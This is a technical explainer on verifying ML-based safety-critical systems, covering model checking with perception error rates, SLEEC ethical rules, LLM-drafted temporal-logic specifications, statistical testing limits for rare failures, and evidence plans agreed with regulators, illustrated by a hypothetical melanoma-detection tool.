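Some steps depend on a choice whose probability nobody knows reliably. For example, a nurse might retake an unreadable photograph or refer the patient immediately. Engineers can represent this with a *Markov decision process*, which is a Markov chain with choices added. The checker computes the worst result that any pattern of choices could produce. In the example, always retaking gives a miss rate of 4.4% and always referring gives 4%, so the checker would report 4.4%.

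PRISM and a similar tool, Storm, can handle Markov chains with billions of states, according to *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021). The number of possible states doubles with each yes-or-no variable, so a model with 30 of them can have over a billion states, and one with 40 can have over a trillion. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has more than a million trillion trillion possible versions, far more than these tools can handle. An engineer therefore cannot include in the model every image that a neural network might receive, and has to summarise the network's behaviour instead.

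### Putting a neural network into the model

Another reason not to start with the images is that nobody can write a formula for all the patterns of pixels that show a car, as Seshia (2021) points out in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*. He recommends starting with the whole system. For automatic braking, the requirement could be that the distance between the car and any obstacle always stays above a minimum. This requirement doesn't mention the neural network, and it separates the network's harmless mistakes from its dangerous ones. If the network mistakes a distant tree for a vehicle, the car may still keep the required distance.

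The model then represents the network's mistakes as measured error rates. Radu Calinescu of the University of York and several co-authors did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for TaxiNet, a network that uses a camera to estimate how far an aircraft on the ground is from the centreline and how far its heading is off.

The method starts with a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true situation. The researchers built theirs from 11,108 test samples, without needing access to the network's internals. Dividing each count by the total for its true situation gives a probability. Suppose the aircraft is left of the centreline in 1,000 images, and the network answers "left" for 950, "centre" for 45 and "right" for five. The probabilities are then 0.95, 0.045 and 0.005.

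These probabilities become transitions in a Markov chain. At each step, the network estimates the aircraft's true position according to the measured probabilities, and the controller steers by that estimate, moving the aircraft to a new position. The model checker can calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Several wrong estimates in a row could take it off the edge, even though a single one may do no harm if the next estimate corrects it.

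But a chain that draws a new error from the same table at every step has the same weakness as the runway example. It treats successive errors in the same position as independent, even though glare or a wet surface may cause many in a row. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reduces this problem with a separate table for each environmental condition. In the runway example, one table for clear weather and one for fog would show the 34-fold difference. This works only for conditions that the developer has thought of and has enough images to measure.

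The error rates are also uncertain, because they come from a limited number of test images. Small uncertainties can become large ones over several steps. If the developer knows only that the runway system's detection rate per frame is between 87% and 93%, the probability of missing a vehicle in five frames in a row is between about one in 27,000 and one in 595,000.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, carry such uncertainty through the calculation with an *interval Markov decision process*. Each transition has a range of probabilities rather than a single value, and the checker searches the ranges for the worst combination. They tried this on automatic braking in a driving simulator, using both an artificial detector and YOLO11, a real object-detection network. For the runway system, the regulator would then see the figure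 of one in 27,000 instead of a misleadingly precise one in 100,000.

The ranges come from statistical estimation, so the final result also depends on the confidence level of those estimates. Using ranges does not compensate for leaving an important condition out of the model. For example, if the detection rate were 20% in fog but the model used a range of 87% to 93%, the check would not cover the fog case.

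### Rules that mix law and ethics

Some requirements combine a deadline or safety duty with a duty to respect a person's wishes. Researchers at York and elsewhere write these as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for turning a principle into such a rule. Ethicists, lawyers, users and engineers first agree on something observable that can stand for the principle. For example, a robot cannot measure autonomy, but it can ask whether a person agrees to a phone call.

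Their example is a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules, in slightly simplified wording, are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

The "unless" part is a *defeater*, an exception that replaces the basic rule. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls such exceptions hedge clauses and describes them as a way to give one principle priority over another in a particular context.

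Each rule looks sensible alone, but software found two problems. The first is a conflict between the fall rule and the smoke rule. Suppose a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The fall rule forbids a call until the fourth minute, while the smoke rule requires one by the third. The researchers resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute, but this protects a person's refusal for only a minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for fire would have preserved the longer ban. People still have to decide which principle takes priority after the software finds a conflict.

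The second problem is that an unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so under the original rule the robot could never call for help for them. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, which means the robot also needs a way to detect whether someone responds.

After correcting the rules, engineers can check a model of the robot against them. In the paper's example, the design team had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker produced a sequence of events in which someone fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot took five minutes to call for help, although the limit was four. Non-specialists can discuss a concrete failure like this more easily than a formula. If the stakeholders cannot agree on the rules, or the robot cannot satisfy them, the project is cancelled.

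Conflicts also occur between official rules that people already follow. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes one in Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook advises drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If someone has parked badly beside such a line, a self-driving car may be unable to obey both rules. A human driver would probably cross the line carefully, but a programmer needs to know in advance which rule takes priority.

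SLEEC rules do not contain probabilities, as Mavridou and colleagues point out. "Call within four minutes" is absolute, but a real robot will sometimes fail to notice a fall. A specification could keep the SLEEC rule's exceptions and require the robot to call within four minutes of a fall with a probability of at least 0.99. For the lesion tool, the specification could require that a patient who does not consent to software assessment gets an appointment with a doctor within 14 days, with a probability of at least 0.95.

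Consistent rules can still be incomplete or unfair. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives the rules a precise logical form but states that an ethical review of the whole system is still essential.

### Using a language model to draft the formula

Large language models can now write many temporal-logic formulas from ordinary English. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six of them on 15 requirements from real software documents. Linear temporal logic has the same operators for time as PCTL but no probabilities. Each model tried each requirement five times, and the researchers judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. On a first attempt, the success rate ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

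The average understates how much the wrong formulas mattered, because some of them looked right. One requirement allowed operators to manually override an automatic mode except under two special conditions. Only about five of the 30 attempts to formalize it were correct. A typical wrong formula required an override to be available when neither condition applied but did not forbid it when one did, so the formula stayed true even when the system broke the requirement.

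The same mistake would be dangerous for the lesion tool. Suppose the requirement is that a nurse may discharge a patient except when the tool has flagged the lesion. A language model might write:

G ((not *flagged*) implies *discharge allowed*)

This formula allows a service to discharge patients with unflagged lesions and places no restriction on how it treats other patients. A service that discharged everyone would satisfy the formula, so a model checker would correctly report success.

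Other studies found related failures. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examined 112 aerospace requirements and described a case in which a language model treated "unless" as "not", when the engineers meant "until this happens". *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement and the program that should implement it. When the program was wrong, the models sometimes wrote weak specifications or ones that repeated the program's mistake. Deriving the specification from the code is therefore risky, because the check may then approve the error it should find. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) warn that a proof of something narrower than the author wanted is worthless, yet it "passes every check".

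One safeguard is to have a language model translate the sentence into logic, translate the formula back into English, and then turn that English into a second formula. Software checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests this method on rules from two Texas legal codes. By an automatic measure, rules that failed the check had changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies a similar check to software requirements, including those for medical devices.

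Agreement between the two formulas is useful evidence, but both can contain the same error. If the first formula leaves out an exception, an accurate translation back into English will leave it out too, and the second formula will match the first. Someone still has to compare the English translation with the original sentence.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating machine-written specifications as candidates that independent tools must check and people may need to review. Writing requirements in FRETISH, a form of structured English, can help with the review because a doctor or regulator can read it much more easily than a formula. Mavridou and colleagues also report that, in one of their projects, translating requirements into FRETISH first gave more accurate formulas than translating them directly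 into logic.

The developer and the regulator can also test the formula without reading it. Before anyone drafts it, they can write short patient histories and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. For the discharge rule, one unacceptable history would be that the tool flags a lesion and the nurse discharges the patient anyway. The faulty formula above would accept that history, which would reveal the missing restriction before a dangerous service passed the model check.

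## Checking the requirement by testing

A model check depends on error rates measured in tests, such as how often a runway camera misses a vehicle. When the whole requirement is a rate, like the lesion tool's 5% limit on missed melanomas, the developer can leave out the model and test the tool directly. The test then has to include enough patients that a tool exceeding the limit is unlikely to pass by luck.

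### A run without failures

Suppose the tool misses a share *p* of melanomas. It catches any one melanoma with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Let α be the permitted chance of passing a tool that is exactly at the threshold, which is 5% for 95% confidence. A run without misses is long enough if:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α, which means *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*)

To keep the chance of passing a tool that fails the requirement below 5%, the test must require the tool to catch 59 melanomas in a row. A tool that barely fails the requirement would catch 58 in a row 5.1% of the time and 59 in a row 4.8% of the time. A worse tool would be even less likely to pass.

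| Threshold | Tests without a failure, 95% confidence | Tests without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| one in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| one in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| one in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

For small thresholds at 95% confidence, the answer is close to 3/*p*, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests.

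The formula assumes that the tester draws cases at random from the operating domain, that one result doesn't affect the chance of another, that the tool doesn't change during testing, and that the tester recognises every failure. To meet the last condition for the lesion tool, every patient needs a reliable diagnosis, including those the tool cleared.

### Allowing some misses

A test that allows no misses is hard on good tools. A tool that misses only 2% of melanomas would catch 59 in a row just 30% of the time, so it would usually fail. The tester can allow *k* misses by enlarging the sample until a tool at the threshold would make *k* or fewer misses at most 5% of the time. The binomial formula gives that probability exactly:

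P(*k* or fewer misses) = Σ [*n*! / (*i*! (*n* − *i*)!)] × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

The table applies this to the lesion tool's 5% threshold at 95% confidence, with melanoma in 2% of photographed patients. That rate may be more realistic for a family doctor's practice than the 5% used in the earlier examples.

| Misses allowed | Melanomas needed | Patients needed at 2% prevalence | Chance that a tool missing 2% passes |
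|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 10,400 | 76% |
| 10 | 336 | 16,800 | 92% |

The tests in every row protect patients equally well, since a tool at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. The larger tests mainly protect the developer of a good tool, by reducing the chance that the tool fails.

The patient numbers are averages. A study of 6,200 people would have only about an even chance of including 124 melanomas, and researchers would need to recruit about 7,200 people to be 95% sure of including that many. Alternatively, they can keep recruiting until the study has 124 melanomas, as long as nobody uses the tool's results to decide when to stop.

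Separate limits for groups make the study much larger. If a group contributes 5% of all melanomas, finding 124 in that group takes 2,480 melanomas in total, or about 124,000 patients. This assumes that clinics recruit whoever comes in. A study that recruited only from the group would need 6,200 people if 2% of them had melanoma, the same rate as among patients overall, but 24,800 if only 0.5% did. Because the limit is per melanoma, the developer could also use 124 stored photographs of confirmed melanomas from the group, provided they resemble the ones family doctors take. Photographs from hospital archives often don't, because they tend to show lesions that already worried a specialist.

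Passing in every group is also hard for a good tool. With ten groups of 124 melanomas each, a tool that misses 2% in every group would pass all ten tests only about one time in 400. With 336 per group, it would still pass all ten less than half the time. A regulator who wants group limits therefore has to accept very large studies, set a looser threshold for each group than for the whole population, or combine some groups.

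### Choosing the calculation

The exact binomial calculation is the right one for a fixed number of yes-or-no results. After the test, it can also give an upper bound on the failure rate, the highest rate that the results do not rule out. If the tool misses four of 100 melanomas, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 8.9%.

Some tests give a score for each case instead. A tester might make 1,000 slightly altered copies of each photograph and record the share that the tool gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, covers averages of such scores. If *n* independent scores must all lie between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the measured one by more than this margin with probability at most α:

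margin = √[ln(1/α) / (2*n*)]

The inequality holds for any distribution of scores within that range, but its bound is looser than necessary for yes-or-no results. For four misses in 100, it gives an upper bound of 16.2% instead of 8.9%. For a 5% threshold, it requires 600 melanomas without a miss instead of 59. The gap widens as the threshold *p* gets stricter, because the required number grows with 1/*p*² rather than 1/*p*.

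A sequential test suits cases that arrive one at a time, especially when each one is expensive or exposes someone to risk. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. The tester compares two possibilities, for example that the lesion tool misses 2% of melanomas or that it misses 5%, and keeps a running ratio of the probability of the results under the first to their probability under the second. The ratio starts at 1. Each melanoma the tool catches multiplies it by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each miss multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The tool passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 0.1.

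A tool that misses 5% or more of melanomas has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, even though the tester checks the result after every patient. A tool that made no mistakes would pass after 97 melanomas, and one with two misses after 158. These numbers are higher than 59 and 124 because the tester checks repeatedly. But repeated checking can also stop a bad tool early. One that missed three of the first 17 melanomas would fail immediately.

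### A certificate based on a public number

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) combines this kind of testing with a two-stage legal procedure. The procedure is meant to supply the number that the EU's AI Act leaves out, along with a way to check it.

In the first stage, before testing, a public authority sets and publishes the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input changes that the system must tolerate, ε. The changes might be glare, a scratched lens or a differently worded request. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which allows some accidents in return for mobility, and insist that engineers cannot derive it.

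In the second stage, the developer or an independent assessor estimates the failure rate and puts an upper bound on it. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than δ. The test doesn't require access to the system's internal workings, so an outside body could repeat it. The certificate covers only inputs within ε, so a monitor should detect when the system leaves that range and switch it to a safe fallback. A material update requires a new test against the same ε and δ. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, fairness or explainability.

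For the second stage, they use two existing tools. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe the first, which examines one image at a time:

1. Start from an image that the network classifies correctly, and make many copies with small random changes. The main experiments used 1,000.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If they don't, apply a standard mathematical transformation and check again.
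4. Use the curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a limit, such as 60%.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. They calculated from the curve that about 4% of altered copies would exceed the 60% limit.

The second tool, gRoMA, runs RoMA on a sample of images from one category, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tried it on a network that sorts small images into ten categories, using 100 images from each. The robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

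Separating the authority's decision from the measurement is the strongest part of the proposal. It does not require RoMA, since a regulator could set δ for missed melanomas and have an assessor use the binomial formula to check whether a system meets it. A regulator using RoMA would need clearer notation, because Levy and Perl also use δ for the confidence limit in the fourth step.

### How far the tools can reach

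Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%. The figure comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared RoMA with an algorithm that divides up the whole input space and measures the part where the network fails. The comparison used twelve small networks, including five from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The exact algorithm finished on only six, all artificial examples, and on those the two methods differed by at most one percentage point. It had not finished on the aircraft networks after 24 hours, so there were no exact results to compare with RoMA's.

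The six networks also failed on 11% to 95% of inputs. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at those rates, but it is ten million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. RoMA can also make a network seem safer than it is. It estimated one network's failure rate at 9.6% when the exact rate was 10.6%.

RoMA has trouble with very rare failures because it has to extrapolate. The highest of 1,000 scores from a normal curve is typically about three standard deviations above the average. To claim a failure rate of one in a billion, the tester has to assume that the curve keeps its shape out to six standard deviations. A check on 1,000 scores can show only that they look normal where there are data. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13% of images gave normally distributed scores before the transformation, and in two of the runs RoMA produced no result for about 10%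 and 18% of images. Levy and Perl suggest redefining ε until the scores become normal, or checking every possible input where there are few enough. Redefining ε is risky if it removes the inputs on which the network behaves strangely.

The error bound in gRoMA has a different weakness. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a range that the scores cannot leave, and for robustness scores that range is 0% to 100%. With that range, 100 images are too few, because the inequality would allow up to a 61% chance that the true average is more than five percentage points worse than the measured one. *gRoMA* reports chances below 0.16% because it uses a much narrower range, calculated from the spread of the sampled scores. One unusually fragile image with a score outside that range could invalidate the bound. Even if the bound is right, a score of 99.52% with a five-point tolerance is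 compatible with a failure rate of about 5%.

Both tools also start only from images that the network classifies correctly. The network in the gRoMA experiment misclassified 6.3% of its ordinary test images, and these errors do not lower its robustness scores. A lesion tool could miss one melanoma in five and still score almost 100%, provided small changes rarely altered its correct answers. RoMA measures stability, which deserves its own requirement, but a regulator shouldn't accept a stability score in place of the miss rate.

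Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with a camera system for automatic emergency braking. They borrow aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. They say the system would get a certificate if its bound were low enough, but they report no measured rate. They call the example a proof of concept and leave a test on a real system to future work.

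Such a test probably could not succeed as described. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size needed for one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images per second, processing them would take about 73,000 years. Under the zero-failure rule, 4.6 × 10⁹ images without a failure would be enough, and processing them at the same speed would take under 80 minutes. However, they would have to be separate images drawn from real driving, so a developer could not use billions of altered copies of a few thousand pictures instead.

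A rate per altered image is also not a rate per hour. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion. If a system handles *K* inputs per hour for *t* hours, and any wrong output counts as a system failure, then a limit *P* on the whole period allows this rate per input:

*p* = −ln(1 − *P*) / (*K* × *t*), or roughly *P* / (*K* × *t*)

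A camera that takes ten images per second takes 36,000 per hour, so a limit of one failure in a billion hours would allow about one wrong image in 36 trillion if every wrong image caused a failure. In practice, one wrong image rarely causes a crash, so converting the hourly limit to a per-image limit also requires a model of how errors follow one another, as in the runway example in the previous section.

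### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

The difficulty is much older than neural networks. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take about ten billion hours on average, which is over a million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still be too few to estimate the probability reliably.

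They also examined whether engineers could test a program, fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the failure rate of a program fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the flight requirement after they removed 23 bugs. But the remaining bugs are the ones that appear least often, and finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

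Testing faster than real time helps only when a system handles inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input per month could be tested to their limit in 16 days, while a flight controller that receives ten per second would need over a million years. The lesion tool is closer to the first kind. A computer can run it on thousands of stored photographs in an hour, and the constraint is the number of confirmed melanomas.

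Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same limit using Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with an assessor's prior beliefs. If an assessor with no relevant prior knowledge sees a system run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is 50%. To be 50% confident of a billion more hours without failure, the assessor would need to have seen a billion already. An assessor who concludes after only 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed this at the start.

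These limits apply to tests that treat the system as a black box. They don't prove that very reliable software is impossible, and aircraft software has a good record. They also don't affect the lesion tool's 5% requirement, which can be checked with a study of a few thousand patients. For stricter requirements, such as those for self-driving vehicles, engineers have tried to add other evidence or reduce what the test has to show.

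### Adding evidence or reducing the burden

One approach is to include prior evidence in the calculation, but cautiously. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example in which 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, while the other 10% have an accident on one flight in 100. Someone who boards a new type without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in 1,000. Almost all of this risk comes from the small chance that the safety analysis is wrong.

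Safe flights then reduce the estimated risk, because a type that crashes on average once in 100 flights would almost certainly have crashed within 1,000. But nobody knows how often a bad type would crash, so *conservative Bayesian inference* keeps the 90% belief that the type is safe and assumes whichever crash rate for a bad type gives the highest overall risk. After 1,000 safe flights, that rate is about one in 1,000, because a much more dangerous type would probably have crashed and a much safer one would add little risk. The overall risk on the next flight is then about one in 25,000, roughly 25 times lower than the one in 1,000 that an assessor with no prior belief would estimate. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses the same method for catastrophic robot failures, which are too rare for engineers to observe in sufficient numbers.

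*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the worst-case assumption depends on the claim being assessed. An assumption that is pessimistic when estimating the average failure rate can be optimistic when judging whether the rate is below a limit.

The 90% also needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on every one of *n* earlier projects. Starting from ignorance, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes justify a belief of 90%. This holds only if each earlier product was shown to meet the same extreme limit and the new one is similar to them. Assessors claim that some conventional software may be perfect, but Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that this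 claim could apply to a machine-learned model, because its failures are too easy to find.

A developer can also make rare events common in a simulation and correct for it afterwards, a method called *importance sampling*. In the runway example, fog affected one encounter in 1,000 and caused nearly all the misses. A simulation of 10,000 ordinary encounters would produce only three or four misses. With fog in half of them, it would produce about 1,640. Each result in fog then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, because fog is 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality. The weighted total gives a miss rate of about 0.00033, close to the true 0.00034 and much more precise than an estimate from four misses.

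Levy and Katz object that a few results with large weights can distort such an estimate. That could happen here, because each encounter in clear weather gets a weight of about 2. The simulation has roughly a 5% chance of including a miss in clear weather, and a single one would raise the estimate by about 60%. The developer can reduce this risk by running more encounters in clear weather. Hazards that the simulator leaves out or misrepresents are harder to deal with, because weighting cannot correct for them. If fog is twice as common as the developer assumed, the true miss rate is almost twice the estimate.

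Engineers can also design a system so that no single part needs an extremely low failure rate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions a software-based primary safety system that is allowed to fail on one demand in 1,000, and a hardwired secondary system with a stricter target. Testers can check the one-in-1,000 rate with 2,995 successful demands. In an AI system, a simple checker can monitor the complex part and hand control to a fallback when something looks wrong.

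As with the lesion tool's backup checks, the design works only if the parts rarely fail together. Suppose two systems each fail on one demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million. If they share one failure in ten, both fail on one in 10,000, but testing each system separately would not reveal the difference. Butler and Finelli conclude that no practical experiment could establish independence at very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. A regulator should therefore ask for a direct test of the combined system, down to the lowest failure rate that is practical to test.

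Finally, a developer can limit exposure while gathering evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving vehicles in which each stage of deployment is only as large as the evidence so far supports, and safe operation at that stage justifies the next. The lesion tool could similarly start in a few clinics where a doctor reviews every photograph it clears. The early patients still bear more risk than later ones, so they need to know they are part of a trial.

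### What breaks the guarantee

A test result can be arithmetically correct and still mislead because one of the assumptions behind it was false.

The first threat is an unrepresentative sample. Bensalem and colleagues define a failure rate by weighting each possible input by how likely it is in use, so a test with the wrong mix of inputs measures a different rate. The hypothetical lesion tool missed 3% of melanomas when the lesion was dark and the photograph sharp, but 6.0% overall in a clinic with more pale lesions and blurred pictures. If a test allowed two misses in 124 melanomas, the tool would have a 2% chance of passing with cases from that clinic, but a 28% chance if the developer used only dark melanomas in sharp photographs. To prevent this, the specification can require the test to use consecutive patients from clinics chosen at random by someone other than the developer. The test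 report should then compare its mix of lesions and photographs with that in ordinary use, and account for every patient left out.

Correlated cases make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the developer collects 124 photographs by taking four of each of 31 melanomas, and the tool gives the same answer to all four. The test allows two misses, but one missed melanoma now counts as four, so the tool must catch all 31. A tool that misses 5% of melanomas would pass 20% of the time, instead of the 5% expected with 124 independent cases. The developer can avoid this by counting melanomas instead of photographs and including only one per patient. Patients from the same clinic may also have correlated results, because they share a camera and a doctor. A common approximation multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of melanomas per clinic and *r* is the correlation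 between their results. With 20 per clinic and a correlation of 0.05, the study needs about 242 melanomas instead of 124, so it is better to recruit a few patients from each of many clinics.

If assessors cannot rule out correlation between tests, a long run of successes may even lower their confidence in a system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* finds that a cautious assessor's confidence can rise at first and then fall towards zero as successes accumulate. One way to understand this is that a very long perfect run could mean either that the system is excellent or that the tests are so alike that they keep missing the same fault. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which uses a simple reactor protection system as its example, shows that the fall does not happen when the assessor starts with some confidence that the system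 has no faults. That confidence is rarely justified for a machine-learned tool, so its testers have more reason to vary the cases deliberately.

Repeating a test until the system passes invalidates the confidence level, just as picking the best of several analyses does. A tool that misses exactly 5% of melanomas has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries on new patients. The developer should register every test before it starts and report all of them. If the regulator allows a second attempt, it can split the 5% allowed chance of a wrongful pass equally between the two. Each attempt then needs 97.5% confidence, which takes 72 melanomas without a miss instead of 59.

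After a failure, developers will want to fix the tool and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 argument by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to count both the failure and the earlier successes, and to assume that the fix changed nothing. Suppose the lesion tool misses the tenth melanoma in a test that allows no misses. A fresh start would require 59 more melanomas, but the rule for one miss requires 93 in total, or 83 more. If the tool instead misses the fiftieth melanoma, keeping the record would require only 43 more. Since a fix can also introduce new faults, the regulator should require whichever number is larger, and also apply the stricter confidence level for a second attempt.

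Even a perfect test's result can stop holding when conditions change. A phone maker may change how its camera sharpens pictures, clinics may start to photograph different kinds of patients, or the developer may update the model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to predict reliability in one setting from tests in another. Researchers have since found ways to carry some evidence across an update, but the methods described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* rely on assumptions, such as that the update was an improvement. The certificate should therefore name the software version, the cameras and the range of patients, and lapse when any of them changes materially, unless the developer can justify carrying the evidence over. Clinics also need to monitor what they can see immediately,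 such as the share of blurred photographs and the referral rate, because a missed melanoma may not be discovered for a year or more.

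## Agreeing the specification with the regulator before testing

Even a well-designed test of the lesion tool is useful only if the regulator accepts the result. If the developer and the regulator wait until the test is over to discuss it, the developer may learn that the regulator wanted different clinics or counts unreadable photographs as misses. A study of thousands of patients could then be unusable, and both sides would already know which choices make the tool pass. They can avoid this by agreeing an *evidence plan* before testing. This document states which tests and analyses will count and what result passes.

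### What the plan has to settle

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) explains why a developer cannot simply take the plan from existing rules. An authority issues regulations, an independent body certifies that a system complies with them, and standards give guidance on proving it. But Fisher and colleagues found that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for software to check, and that most standards gave little guidance on autonomy or uncertainty.

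Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers, and a regulator has to supply something different for each. The reactions layer handles fast, low-level control, such as keeping a car in its lane, and needs numerical limits. The rules layer needs explicit rules with their exceptions. The principles layer needs priorities for when rules conflict, such as whether a car may briefly drive on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They add that a certifier sometimes has to know why a system acted as it did. A car that speeds because it misread the speed limit has a different fault from one that speeds to avoid a collision, so the regulator may also need to specify what the system records.

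The lesion tool is simpler than a car, but its regulator has similar decisions to make. It must set a limit on missed melanomas and decide who examines patients whose photographs are unreadable and what happens when a patient refuses assessment by software.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, suggests a starting point. Before discussing approval routes in detail, authorities can ask applicants to describe a system's function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring after deployment. An evidence plan also needs the pass mark and rules for what happens if the test goes badly. A short one for the lesion tool might look like this, with a public authority setting the limits:

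| Item | What the developer and regulator agree |
|---|---|
| Measures | melanomas missed, per melanoma; harmless lesions referred, per harmless lesion |
| Operating domain | adults; one lesion per photograph; named cameras and lens; no lesions under hair or on palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes |
| Thresholds | at most 5% of melanomas missed overall, and 10% among patients with the two darkest skin types; at most 30% of harmless lesions referred |
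| Confidence level | 97.5% for each limit at each attempt |
| Pass mark for melanomas | at most 10 misses in 364 overall, and at most 2 in a separate sample of 70 from patients with the two darkest skin types |
| Unreadable photographs | a melanoma counts as referred if a doctor examines the patient within 14 days, and otherwise as missed |
| Correct diagnosis | a biopsy where one exists; otherwise the agreed opinion of three dermatologists and a year of follow-up |
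| Main test data | consecutive patients from about 360 family practices that the regulator picks at random |
| Tester | a university trials unit that the regulator chooses; it holds all the test data, and the developer pays it in advance |
| Retest | one, on new patients, after the developer explains the failure; the regulator publishes both results |
| Changes that reopen the plan | a new model version, camera or patient group, or a change in how doctors use the answer, unless the plan already provides a test for that change |

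The confidence level is 97.5% because the plan allows a retest. A single attempt at 95% confidence would need 336 melanomas in the main sample instead of 364, so the retest option adds about 1,400 patients to the first study if 2% of patients have melanoma. A tool that misses 2% of melanomas in every group would have about a 74% chance of meeting both melanoma limits at the first attempt and about a 93% chance within two.

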